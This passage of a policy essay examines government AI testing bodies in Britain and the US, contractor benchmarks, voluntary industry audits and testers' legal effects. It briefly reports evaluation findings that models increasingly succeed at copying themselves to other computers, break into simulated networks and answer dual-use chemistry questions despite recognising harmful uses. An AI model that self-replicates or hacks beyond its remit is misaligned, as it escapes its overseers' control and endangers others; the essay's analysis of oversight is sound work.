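Even an agency with 200 staff cannot employ a specialist in every danger it might need to test for. Agencies fill the gaps by borrowing people, tests and equipment.

Intelligence and security agencies can supply secret knowledge and classified computer systems. The US centre gets this help through its TRAINS Taskforce, and the UK institute gets it through partners such as the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). But these agencies put their own work first. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister told a parliamentary committee that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted cyberattacks that month than in the previous six months combined, according to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). NCSC experts who are responding to attacks have no time to help design simulations. Security agencies may also insist on keeping the results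 secret. The US centre depends partly on the NSA, which now helps lead a separate testing process and could replace the centre.

The US government can also turn to federally funded research and development centres, which are laboratories that it pays for but that universities, nonprofits or companies run. One is Los Alamos, which designs nuclear weapons. Such a laboratory can employ physicists and chemists with security clearances for decades, which a small testing agency could not afford. But each laboratory has a government sponsor, whose priorities determine how much time its experts can spare. A testing agency with little money of its own is in a weak position to ask for more.

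Agencies can have contractors build tests for them. The US centre announced a partnership with Scale AI, a company that builds systems for testing AI, in February 2025. The partnership produced its first benchmark, DualChem, 20 months later. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as a set of 600 chemistry questions on subjects such as designing molecules and making compounds. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. The answers could serve harmless or harmful purposes, which makes the questions harder for a model to judge than an open request for a weapon.

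Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They answered roughly half the questions correctly on average, and the best reached about 67 per cent. The models' assessments of how dangerous a question was often differed from those of experts. Models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use. Scale's researchers did not find that models refused more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, although they had expected to.

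The government chose chemistry and contributed its knowledge of the risks, while Scale supplied people with experience of building tests and kept the questions private. This division of work was sensible, since a team the size of the US centre's would have struggled to write and check 600 expert questions while also testing new models.

The government still relies on Scale to have written good questions, to keep them secret and to update them when models improve. Scale hopes for more of this work. Its head of policy, Max Fenkell, said the company could "easily go build this over and over again" for other subjects. The more tests it builds, the harder it will be for the government to switch to another supplier or to notice a weakness that all the tests share. Scale also has a possible conflict of interest, because Meta, which develops its own frontier models, bought 49 per cent of the company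 in June 2025. That does not make DualChem unreliable, but the centre needs enough chemists and test designers of its own to check the work. Fenkell agreed that the government should analyse the results and make the policy decisions itself.

Private evaluators such as METR and Irregular can contribute whole teams with recent experience of frontier models. They can also check a government agency's work, as the institute wanted METR to do after the July incident. Their independence is limited because they also need developers to give them access, and some earn money from developers. If a government and a private evaluator both use Inspect and reach a model through the same company's systems, an error in Inspect or those systems could mislead them both, so matching results would be weaker evidence than they seem.

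Developers sometimes provide resources to government bodies. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats, is to receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The lab is separate from the testing institute, but similar funding would be risky for testers. Credits cost a company little to give, and a public body that plans its work around them will struggle if the company withdraws them. An agency that tests the same company's models should pay for its use of any model on sale and accept free access only to models it cannot buy.

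### Whether government can keep up

In three years Britain went from one AI researcher in the responsible ministry to more than 100 technical staff at the UK institute. Those staff found faults in safeguards that leading companies then fixed, and less than a month after GPT-6 Astra's launch they published results that complicated OpenAI's own. This record answers much of the sceptics' argument that governments will always be behind in AI because companies can outbid them for talent, the civil service moves slowly, and a new model may arrive before officials have finished testing the last one.

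The government's claims for the institute are harder to check. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a written answer given to Parliament in March, Narayan said the institute's tests had identified a large number of vulnerabilities, but many minor faults would be less impressive than a few serious ones. The accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 are better evidence because they describe particular faults.

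AISI has also spotted some abilities early. It began testing whether models could copy themselves to other computers when they almost always failed, and found that success rates rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. If it had waited until the danger was obvious, it would have no early results to compare with the later ones.

An evaluator can spend less than a developer because testing a frontier model costs far less than training one. The evaluator needs enough skill and computing power to find out what the finished model can do. Britain's experience suggests that a government can afford this, and that the US centre's troubles come more from political choices than from inherent limits on public bodies. Other countries might find it harder than Britain did, because London already had Google DeepMind and a large community of AI researchers, and the institute had strong support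 from successive prime ministers.

The July incident shows that the institute's safety procedures did fall behind its own findings. It had measured the rapid growth in models' hacking abilities more carefully than almost anyone, yet it kept giving models the internet access it had considered safe for weaker ones.

Testing agencies may also find it harder to keep up with the companies. In the letter Burnham quoted on 30 November, the institute reported evidence that companies' use of AI to build their next models was speeding up development. Testers can use AI too, but people still have to check the important results, and they can read only so many in the week before a launch.

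Burnham's plans could stretch the staff further. One of the four principles he presented that day was independent verification, possibly by experts working inside the AI companies, according to Byrne's transcript. If the institute supplied five experts to each of five companies, that would take about a quarter of its technical staff. Cavanaugh and Camilleri already worry about overstretching the staff, and advise the institute not to become a research funder or lead the adoption of AI in public services. It already funds some research through its Alignment Project, which has awarded more than £27 million to over 60 teams. The institute has also studied how chatbots affect voters and how AI changes office work. If it has to monitor companies continuously as well as test their new models, it will need to hire many more people or hand some of that research to others.

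## Whether government testing makes companies more credible

AI companies have lobbied for more government testing of their own products, which few industries do. One explanation is that customers may be more willing to buy a model if they know a government laboratory has examined it.

The argument that government testing makes companies more credible starts from the premise that buyers cannot judge for themselves whether a frontier model is safe. The developer's assurance is little evidence, since a company would give the same assurance whether its model was safe or dangerous. An outside tester can, at least sometimes, tell a safe model from a dangerous one. On this argument, buyers who trust the tester then prefer the model that did well, and its developer sells more.

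The economist George Akerlof described the underlying problem in 1970, using the market for second-hand cars. Sellers know which cars are bad and buyers don't, so buyers will pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars then keep them, so the average car gets worse and prices fall further. An inspection by a mechanic can solve this problem if buyers believe the mechanic. Certification works the same way on a larger scale. An organisation with a reputation to lose inspects the product and announces the result, and people who can't inspect it themselves rely on that result.

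Frontier models fit this picture only partly. A hospital can find out within weeks whether a model summarises patients' notes accurately. It has no good way to find out whether the model would help a stranger make a biological weapon, and it may not pay much extra to prevent that, because most of the harm would fall on other people. The hospital has a stronger interest in whether an AI agent on its computers will stay within its instructions or let an attacker take over. Government testing should therefore help sales most when it covers faults that hurt the customer, such as the flaws in ChatGPT Agent that the US centre found in 2025, but much of the testing concerns dangers to other people.

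### Who argues that testing builds trust

OpenAI has made the most detailed request. Its *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), published on 3 June, called for Congress and the administration to strengthen the US centre as the government's main institution for frontier AI safety. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, went through the proposal clause by clause. OpenAI wanted the centre to have permanent legal status and a director who reports to a cabinet-level official. Once the centre had enough expertise, the most capable models would have to go through its tests before release. Developers would publish the findings and explain how they had responded.

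However, the centre would not be able to block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. OpenAI also wanted civilian scientists to do the work, but the White House had just put the NSA in charge of evaluating risks (SiliconANGLE, *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety*, 2026).

Anthropic writes on its *Policy* page that AI companies "shouldn't be the only ones deciding whether their systems are safe" and that telling the public about a model's risks improves trust. In its framework for governments, Anthropic (2026) states that "self-assessment is not enough" and supports some way of blocking or deterring the release of models that pose catastrophic risks.

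Trade bodies make the link to sales more openly. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute* quotes a letter in which technology companies and safety groups urged Congress to give the US institute a legal basis. The signers called its tools and guidelines the foundation for "widespread adoption of the technology" and repeated the institute's own phrase, "safety breeds trust". ITI, an industry association, and ARI, a campaign group, organised the letter to Congress about the institute that October (ITI and ARI, 2024). Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, as did Lockheed Martin and Intuit, which are known mainly for weapons and accounting software rather than frontier models.

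The industry's support continued after the change of administration. In 2025, Business Software Alliance's *BSA Welcomes Creation of Center for AI Standards and Innovation* described the renamed centre as a source of "clarity and consistency" in American testing. In July 2026, Business Software Alliance (2026) told senators that it advocates policies that build trust in technology so that every industry can benefit from innovation. The Software & Information Industry Association backed a bill to give the centre legal authority, in a statement published by Senator Young's office. Some consumer advocates agree with the companies on this point. A coalition letter from Public Knowledge (2025) argued that better measurement of AI by NIST would build public trust and protect people from harm.

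These statements show that many companies expect to gain from a government tester, but not that the gain comes from credibility. A trade body that simply preferred a friendly technical agency to a strict regulator would have written much the same letters. The letters are also mostly about trust in AI as a whole. If testing makes the public less afraid of AI, every developer sells more, including one whose models did badly in the tests. The safest developer gains an advantage over its rivals only if customers can see how each company's models did.

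### What a good result is worth

An invented example shows how much a test can change a buyer's mind. Suppose that 80 per cent of new models are safe enough for some purpose, and that a test passes 95 per cent of those. Suppose it also wrongly passes 40 per cent of the unsafe ones. The chance that a model which passed is safe is then

(0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.40) = 0.76 / 0.84 ≈ 0.90.

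The buyer's confidence rises from 80 to about 90 per cent. If the test passes only 10 per cent of unsafe models, it rises to 0.76 / 0.78, or about 97 per cent. If the test passes unsafe models as often as safe ones, the buyer's confidence stays at 80 per cent, no matter how impressive the laboratory is.

| Share of unsafe models that pass | Chance that a model is safe if it passes | Chance that a model is safe if it fails |
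|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 80% |
| 40% | 90% | 25% |
| 10% | 97% | 18% |

The buyer's remaining risk falls from 20 per cent to about 10 per cent with the weaker test and to under 3 per cent with the stronger one. Almost all of the difference between the two tests comes from the stronger one catching more unsafe models. Testers with three days and a small computing budget will miss dangers they would have found in three weeks, so a company that gives them too little time makes its own good result less valuable.

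All of this assumes the buyer learns the result. If every company takes part and nobody publishes the results, a buyer who hears that a model "underwent government testing" should still put its chance of being safe at 80 per cent. Taking part would be informative only if companies with unsafe models tended to stay away. If half of them did, and every company with a safe model took part, the figure would rise to 0.80 / 0.90, or about 89 per cent. But most leading American developers now give models to the US centre, so taking part does little to distinguish one from another.

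A company with an excellent test result would want to announce it, so in theory buyers could infer that a company that announces nothing probably did worse. This inference works only if buyers know that the company was free to publish. A developer can now blame its silence on classified tests, confidentiality terms or the administration's halt to the US centre's reports, and buyers cannot check whether the explanation is true.

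Real evaluations also rarely produce a simple pass. A customer has to decide whether to buy based on a result such as six successes in ten attempts at a simulated network. Specialists at a bank may manage that, but a small business probably won't.

### Reasons to doubt the testers' independence

A buyer who distrusts the tester will discount a good result. If the buyer in the example thinks there is one chance in five that officials would turn any failure on the stronger test into a pass, the buyer would expect unsafe models to pass 28 per cent of the time. The buyer's confidence after a pass would then drop from 97 to about 93 per cent, and the remaining risk would grow from 2.6 to 6.8 per cent. Suspicion would have this effect even if the officials had never interfered with a result.

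The US centre has given outsiders more reason for suspicion. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information on 12 October, described a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. Cairncross was also among the officials who told the centre in June to stop publishing. The informal reporting line to the White House that ABC News described in November is another reason for suspicion.

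The White House's interests in the results make it an awkward supervisor. It wants American companies to lead the world in AI, and it has quarrelled with at least one of them. According to Gizmodo, the administration labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in 2026 after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". People could therefore see a bad result for Anthropic's next model as punishment, even if it were accurate, or a good result for a favoured company as a reward.

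Supporters have reasonable arguments for the move. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where decisions on AI are made. According to ABC News, others argue that being closer to the president might bring the centre more money. In the invented example, the move could be worthwhile if that money turned the weaker test into the stronger one. Confidence after a pass would rise from 90 to 97 per cent, and suspicion of interference would reduce it only to about 93 per cent. But Congress could increase the centre's small budget without putting its staff under the president's advisers. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such institutions.

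The testing under Executive Order 14409 has a different weakness. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the director of the NSA helps set the classified standard for a covered frontier model and also decides which models meet it. Liu argues that the whole framework is less credible because nobody outside the agencies involved can check the standard or catch a mistake in applying it.

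Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and parts of MITRE, as outside assessors. The centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for income. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Outside assessment would help catch technical errors, but it would do less to make testing independent of government, because the centres get much of their work from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. Customers would also have to trust the assessors, since the benchmark would remain secret.

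Companies also have leverage over testers. An agency without legal powers needs the developer's goodwill to see the next model, so it might be tempted to soften its report on the current one. The UK institute's critical report on GPT-6 Astra suggests that the institute can resist this temptation. The more serious danger may be that testers make concessions outsiders never see, such as dropping a test because the company finds it annoying.

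Staff who move between companies and agencies create a similar problem. Khan considers this movement almost unavoidable, since few people outside the leading companies have the necessary experience. OpenAI proposed that industry researchers work temporarily at the centre, but Khan notes that it suggested no specific rules on conflicts of interest. Such rules could stop people from testing a former employer's models and make them wait before taking a job with a company whose models they have tested. But an agency that bars too many experts will run weaker tests. A buyer may be better off with a former OpenAI engineer who finds nine in ten dangerous models than with an impartial newcomer who finds six in ten.

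Regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it is meant to check, can happen through the choice of test, without bribery or even a change of loyalty. Under OpenAI's proposal, the centre would work with developers on methods for measuring how much AI is speeding up its own development, and would rely partly on measurements that the companies supply. Khan accepts that the centre needs the industry's knowledge but wants public officials to have the final say over its methods, publish them and have outsiders validate them. Otherwise the centre could lend the "credibility of government judgment" to industry preference. Khan thinks that would be worse than having a more modest agency. This is right for buyers, who already discount a company's own claims but may not do so when a government repeats them.

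### Whether the tester should also be the regulator

A tester that could also block a model would be harder for companies to ignore. Whether customers would trust it more is less clear.

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a position paper drawn up with people from industry, universities and civil society, recommended that the UK's AI Safety Institute become an independent technical body in law, with limited political control and no regulatory powers. The paper compared this body to Britain's National Physical Laboratory and to NIST, which people respect for their expertise. It argued that regulatory powers would undermine the institute's position as a trusted adviser and its productive relationship with industry.

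The concern that companies will be less open with a regulator is realistic. A developer that shows an unfinished model to a scientist may get useful advice, but showing it to a regulator may give the regulator evidence for a fine, so the developer's lawyers will want to decide what the regulator sees. Separating testing from regulation also makes it easier to admit mistakes. Unlike a separate laboratory, a regulator that approved a model last year has a reason to play down evidence that the model is dangerous.

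Khan's criticism of OpenAI's proposal shows a drawback that separation can have. A government evaluator that cannot withhold permission is, in Khan's words, effectively "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement". That may be enough for most problems, because embarrassment and the threat of lawsuits will push companies to fix them, but it is not enough for a catastrophe, which a later court award cannot undo. Khan also objects to letting a company release its model whenever the centre runs out of time, because the safeguard would then be weakest when the centre was busiest. A short extension would avoid this without giving officials an indefinite veto.

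A power to block models would also make testing more useful to ordinary buyers. Patients don't read clinical trials, because they assume a medicine that failed them would not be in the pharmacy. If a regulator kept dangerous models off the market, a small business could make the same assumption instead of interpreting test reports. But all approved models would have the same official status, so the developer of an exceptionally safe model would gain little over a rival that barely qualified. Companies would also have far more reason to lobby, flatter or hire the officials, because the decision would matter much more to them.

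Under Anthropic's framework, an outside evaluator would examine the model and publish its view of the company's risk report. A government agency could then act on a fixed list of failures, including a missing evaluation, an unqualified evaluator, too little time or access, and a finding that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm. Under one option, the agency could not act on its own assessment of the risk. Under another, it would have to ask a court to impose any penalty.

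This arrangement fits the credibility argument well, because the evaluator would have no decision to defend and the company could not simply ignore a bad report. Its credibility would still depend heavily on who chooses the evaluator. Anthropic also hopes that a government agency will eventually be able to do the evaluating. If one does, evaluating and deciding should be left to different agencies, or at least to officials who don't report to the same person.

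Britain could have made its institute legally independent without giving it regulatory powers. The Tony Blair Institute warned in 2024 that an earlier body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, was less effective because it never became independent as planned. The AI bill expected to make the UK institute independent never came, so the institute can keep publishing critical results only as long as ministers allow it.

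### How customers and investors respond

There is little direct evidence that government testing wins customers. Supporters of the idea mostly assert that testing builds trust and that trust increases sales, and the companies have obvious reasons to believe this or to want legislators to believe it.

The closest evidence comes from an experiment on a related question. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) describes a simulated market in which people choose whether to use AI systems, some of which are lemons. The researchers varied how much participants knew about each system's quality. Some lemons did well in outside tests, so a high-accuracy label was only partly reliable, but a low-accuracy label always identified a lemon. The researchers reason that even a simple badge can reduce harmful use of AI if low-accuracy labels reliably identify lemons.

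This fits the invented example, where a fail from a good test changes a buyer's mind far more than a pass. It also suggests that publishing bad results matters more than giving awards. But the labels described accuracy, which users can benefit from directly, and the market was a simulation. A company choosing a supplier also considers price, speed, existing contracts and its programmers' preferences, and may give a government finding on biological weapons much less weight.

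Investors have more reason to look for outside assurance. Anthropic's prospectus for its planned share sale warned that the company could face "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and that errors, misalignment or security failures by autonomous systems might have real-world consequences, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. An investor who read that would presumably want to know what an independent tester had found. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for outside assessment of AI companies, lists more confident investment and deployment among the benefits. These are reasons to expect investors to care about government test results, but they don't show whether a good result has ever made it cheaper for a developer to raise money.

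The companies' behaviour is mixed evidence that testing makes them more credible. They spend staff time on government tests that no law requires, so they must expect some benefit. That benefit need not be credibility, since they also get free expert help in finding flaws and avoid annoying a government that can impose export controls. OpenAI's one-page summary of GPT-6 Astra's safety did not mention the government tests, which suggests that the company did not consider them a strong selling point. But the British findings were unflattering, so the omission may only show that companies prefer to advertise good news.

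It should be possible to collect better evidence. The UK institute published its critical report on Astra after the model went on sale. A researcher with sales data could check whether, after the report, companies that use AI agents for security work bought less of it than companies with less reason to worry. Insurers could say whether a published government result changes what they charge. For now, the credibility benefit is plausible, but there is little measurement to support it.

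### Testing as advertising

Critics of voluntary testing worry that companies will use it to look safe without becoming safer. Many people who hear that government scientists examined a model will assume that the scientists approved it. Anthropic says on its policy page that it submits its models to the British and American testers. The statement appears to be true for most of its models, and Anthropic makes it while arguing for stricter rules. But the statement doesn't include any results, so a customer can't learn from it whether any of those models did well.

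A detailed result can also mislead. When the UK institute reports that a model is the first to break into a difficult simulated network, it means this as a warning, but a customer who wants a powerful programming assistant may take it as a recommendation, and the company may use it in marketing. Government tests of dangerous abilities are therefore unusual among product tests, because a worrying result can help sell the product. Hardly anyone wants an agent that attacks strangers, so results on safeguards and agent behaviour are less likely to be misread this way.

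The disclaimers that the UK institute attaches to its results help careful readers. A stronger measure would let a company mention a government test only if it also links to a summary of what the testers found, how long they had and which version they tested. The agencies could add this condition to their voluntary agreements without a new law. A company with a good result would lose nothing, so an objection could suggest to customers that the result was poor.

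The objection that government testing serves as advertising for companies is weaker where testing leads to fixes, as it did at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025, because the company then has a real improvement to advertise.

### The September 2026 accord

The companies have since adopted a form of outside checking that they control more closely. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. The one-page document is called both the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

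The companies promised "robust internal controls", an "independent external auditor" to check that the controls work, and a committee of each board of directors to review the auditors' reports. The accord says it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The same article reports that the companies were already doing some of this or had previously promised to.

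Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. He also told reporters, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Competitors have a motive to expose each other's failures, but they usually can't see inside each other's laboratories.

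The industry largely wrote its own commitments. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, came up with the idea for the accord and circulated a draft, with help from Nvidia's Jensen Huang, according to Semafor and Politico reports cited in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Senior figures from Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch where the other companies agreed to the text, but neither company signed. Signing one arrangement evidently does not show enthusiasm for the other, since Microsoft had a testing agreement with the US centre in May but stayed out of the accord, while Meta led the accord but had no testing agreement with the centre in May.

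Zuckerberg said the purpose was to assure Americans that the companies' technology was trustworthy. This is the same credibility argument, but with private auditors instead of government scientists. However, companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, which in the invented example means passing more of the unsafe models. If all six companies hire auditors and none publishes a report, the customer's estimate in that example returns to 80 per cent.

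Anthropic had warned of this danger, which it called "evaluator shopping", in its June framework, three months before it signed the accord. Companies that do this look for the evaluator who will ask least of them. Anthropic suggested that government agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, particularly in high-stakes cases, and that a common industry fund might pay them. It also wanted evaluators to publish their reviews. The accord's reported terms include none of these protections.

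In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation but acknowledged that it left questions open. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord balanced regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including in safety. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" when the consequences of hacking incidents would grow as models improved.

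The accord became more specific on 3 December, when the White House published dates that the six companies had agreed with its AI task force (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have held an independent board committee meeting to review compliance.

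Setting deadlines is progress because it makes broken promises easier to notice. Oddly, though, the auditors are due a month before the standards they will presumably have to audit against. The companies also set those standards themselves, the commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

Governments could make the audits more believable at little cost. The US centre could compare an auditor's conclusions with its own test results, or choose the auditor from a list of qualified firms. Khan questions whether a private auditing industry is needed for roughly five leading developers, because government staff could assess them all directly and would not depend on them for fees. Direct assessment would require a larger and more independent centre than the present one. In the meantime, a company that wants customers to believe its auditor can publish the auditor's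 whole report except for details that would help an attacker.

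## Whether government testing gives companies legal clarity

Trade bodies often say that a government tester would give developers legal clarity. The phrase can mean four things: a single government office to deal with, a known standard to meet, protection from lawsuits and penalties, or one national rule in place of many state rules. As of early December 2026, American testing gives companies a contact in government and some technical feedback, but it doesn't protect them from lawsuits or displace any state law.

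### One office to deal with

According to NIST, the US centre is already industry's main federal contact for testing, joint research and good practice on commercial AI systems. Without it, a developer whose model is strong in chemistry, biology and hacking might have to negotiate confidentiality terms with several agencies and explain the same model to each.

Because of the separate review under Executive Order 14409, the developer of a very capable model may now have to deal with two sets of officials. The centre also can't make promises for the rest of the government. In June 2026, the administration restricted two of Anthropic's models through export controls, which the centre doesn't administer. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress examine how the restrictions affect companies' willingness to comply with the executive order.

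A good result in a government test might help a company argue that it had been careful, but it would not bind prosecutors either. Section 4 of the White House order tells the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. The law firm Ropes & Gray advises companies that run agents to check whether a prosecutor could describe an agent's behaviour as unauthorised access.

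### What standard a model has to meet

The threshold for a covered frontier model is classified, so developers may not know in advance whether a model will cross it. Ropes & Gray adds that the public has had no chance to comment on the criteria, as it usually does with federal standards. The order allows agencies to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", but a developer can learn that its model crosses the threshold and still not know which safeguards would be enough.

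The tests that the US centre and the UK institute run under their agreements with companies are similarly limited. No official tells the company that its model meets a legal standard, because neither country has written one for frontier models as a whole.

Companies' binding duties come from sources other than government testing, such as state laws. California's *SB 53*, which the governor approved on 29 September 2025, was the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety. Its main duties require advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and to report critical safety incidents, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law also protects whistleblowers. New York followed with the RAISE Act, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency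 and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026.

The three laws share many definitions and cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but their deadlines and penalties differ. Most of the details below come from the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The date of the first Illinois audits comes from *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a July 2026 alert by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

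| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |

These laws mostly require a large developer to write down how it manages catastrophic risk, publish the document and follow it. None of them sets a score that a model may not exceed. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that this is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. But this approach leaves the developer to decide how much caution is enough. New York could still add detail, since its Department of Financial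 Services has broad power to make rules under the RAISE Act.

A voluntary government test can become a legal duty when a developer promises it in a published framework. California can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework. A large developer that promises a government test before each major release and then skips one may therefore have broken state law, even though federal officials call the test optional.

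Federal standards can replace state ones only for incident reporting. SB 53 allows California's emergency services office to accept federal laws, regulations or guidance in place of the state's reporting rules if the federal ones are at least as strict. The law firm Davis Polk describes a similar power in New York. Well-written federal guidance could therefore let a company follow one reporting procedure in both states. But no equivalent provision lets a government test replace the framework or the transparency report. The developer can mention the test in its transparency report, where California requires it to describe outside evaluators' role.

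A government test may be more useful legally in Europe. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Its developer has to evaluate the model, including by simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Until formal European standards are ready, a company can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that it complies. Companies that don't sign the code have to show the European Commission in some other way that they comply.

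Signing the code does not give a company a safe harbour, meaning protection from liability. According to the code, following it isn't conclusive proof of compliance. But the Commission must consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine, so signing has some legal value.

The code also expects companies to bring in qualified independent evaluators before they release a model with systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no suitable evaluator is available. The UK institute would presumably qualify, and the US centre might too. Voluntary testing by either one could therefore help a company meet a legal duty in the EU, though it would do almost nothing for the company's legal position at home.

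### Protection from lawsuits and penalties

The executive order offers companies no protection from lawsuits and doesn't address claims by people harmed by a model. Section 5(c) also states that the order creates no "right or benefit, substantive or procedural" that anyone can enforce against the government, a clause presidents routinely include. A company therefore could not use the order to sue if the government kept a model for longer than 30 days or ignored the order's promises of confidentiality. It would have to rely on a separate contract or another law.

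NIST's announcement of the centre's May 2026 agreements doesn't mention any legal protection either. The full agreements are not public, and they may well limit what the government can do with a company's secrets. But the centre could not use them to waive other people's rights. If an AI agent wrecks a hospital's records, the hospital can sue the developer whatever the developer agreed with the Commerce Department, and only legislation could take away that right.

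Some existing laws offer partial protection. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from some lawsuits and antitrust claims when they share information about cyber threats. Ropes & Gray thinks it may cover companies that contribute to the clearinghouse for software flaws set up under Executive Order 14409, as long as the information stays within the statute's limits. The Act might cover details of a newly found software flaw, but almost certainly not a finding that a model gives good advice on growing viruses.

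Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans certain intentional misuses of AI, such as developing a system to encourage self-harm. A company has a defence if it finds a violation through testing, including red teaming, or if it substantially follows NIST's risk management guidance for generative AI. A government test could plausibly help a company use this defence. But the defence applies only to penalties under the act, whose bans have little to do with the catastrophic risks that government evaluators mainly study.

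### When a test result becomes evidence

Testing can also weaken a company's legal position by showing that it knew about a danger. Someone who sues for negligence in an American court must show, among other things, that the company owed a duty of care and failed to act as a reasonable company would have. The company's knowledge of the danger matters a great deal in such a case. The victim's lawyers can use discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents, to ask for test reports and messages between the developer and the testers.

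A formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge shows why a report could matter so much. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is negligent if the burden of a precaution, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L.

Suppose a filter would cost a developer $2 million and would prevent an attack causing $500 million of damage. If the developer reasonably puts the chance of such an attack at 0.1 per cent, the expected loss is $500,000, and leaving the filter out is not negligent under the formula. Then government testers find a weakness that raises the chance to 2 per cent. The expected loss is now $10 million, so leaving the filter out is negligent, and the testers' report proves that the company knew about the weakness.

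Few juries calculate like this, and nobody could estimate these probabilities so exactly, but the timing in the example is realistic. A company that receives a bad result has to fix the fault, or record a good reason for not fixing it, before someone gets hurt. Federal courts don't allow a victim to use repairs made after an injury as proof of negligence, because that would discourage repairs, but this rule often doesn't cover the test report that prompted the repair.

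An unpublished report can still end up in court. Ropes & Gray warns that a party to a lawsuit could subpoena information about flaws that a company had shared with the government. A judge can restrict who sees trade secrets, but the other side's lawyers will usually see them. Classified findings are harder to obtain, since the government can refuse to release state secrets. This can also hurt the company, which may be unable to show a jury a favourable classified result.

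Avoiding government tests would not help a developer much once its model is on sale, because government evaluators can publish results about it anyway. If GPT-6 Astra attacked a real software project, for example, the victim's lawyers could use the UK institute's September report as evidence against OpenAI, and against a customer that had ignored the finding that clearer instructions made attacks rarer.

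Refusing tests also carries legal risk. American courts generally expect a manufacturer to test its products, and a jury will not think well of a company that avoided learning about a danger. Ropes & Gray observes that voluntary schemes tend to become standards of care once most of an industry joins. If five leading developers give models to the US centre and a sixth refuses, the sixth may have to explain why it did less than its competitors.

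Taking part would not be a complete defence, however. In a 1932 case, Hand found tugboats unseaworthy because they carried no working radios to receive storm warnings, although most tugs didn't carry them. He reasoned that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A court could similarly decide that a week of testing was too little for a very capable model, even if every developer allowed only a week.

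On balance, testing probably helps a company legally if it intends to fix what testers find, because a record of finding a flaw and repairing it within a day is good evidence of care. The legal case for testing is weaker for dangers that nobody knows how to fix, because the report is evidence that the company knew about them, and its only effective precaution may be to delay or restrict the model.

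### One national rule in place of state laws

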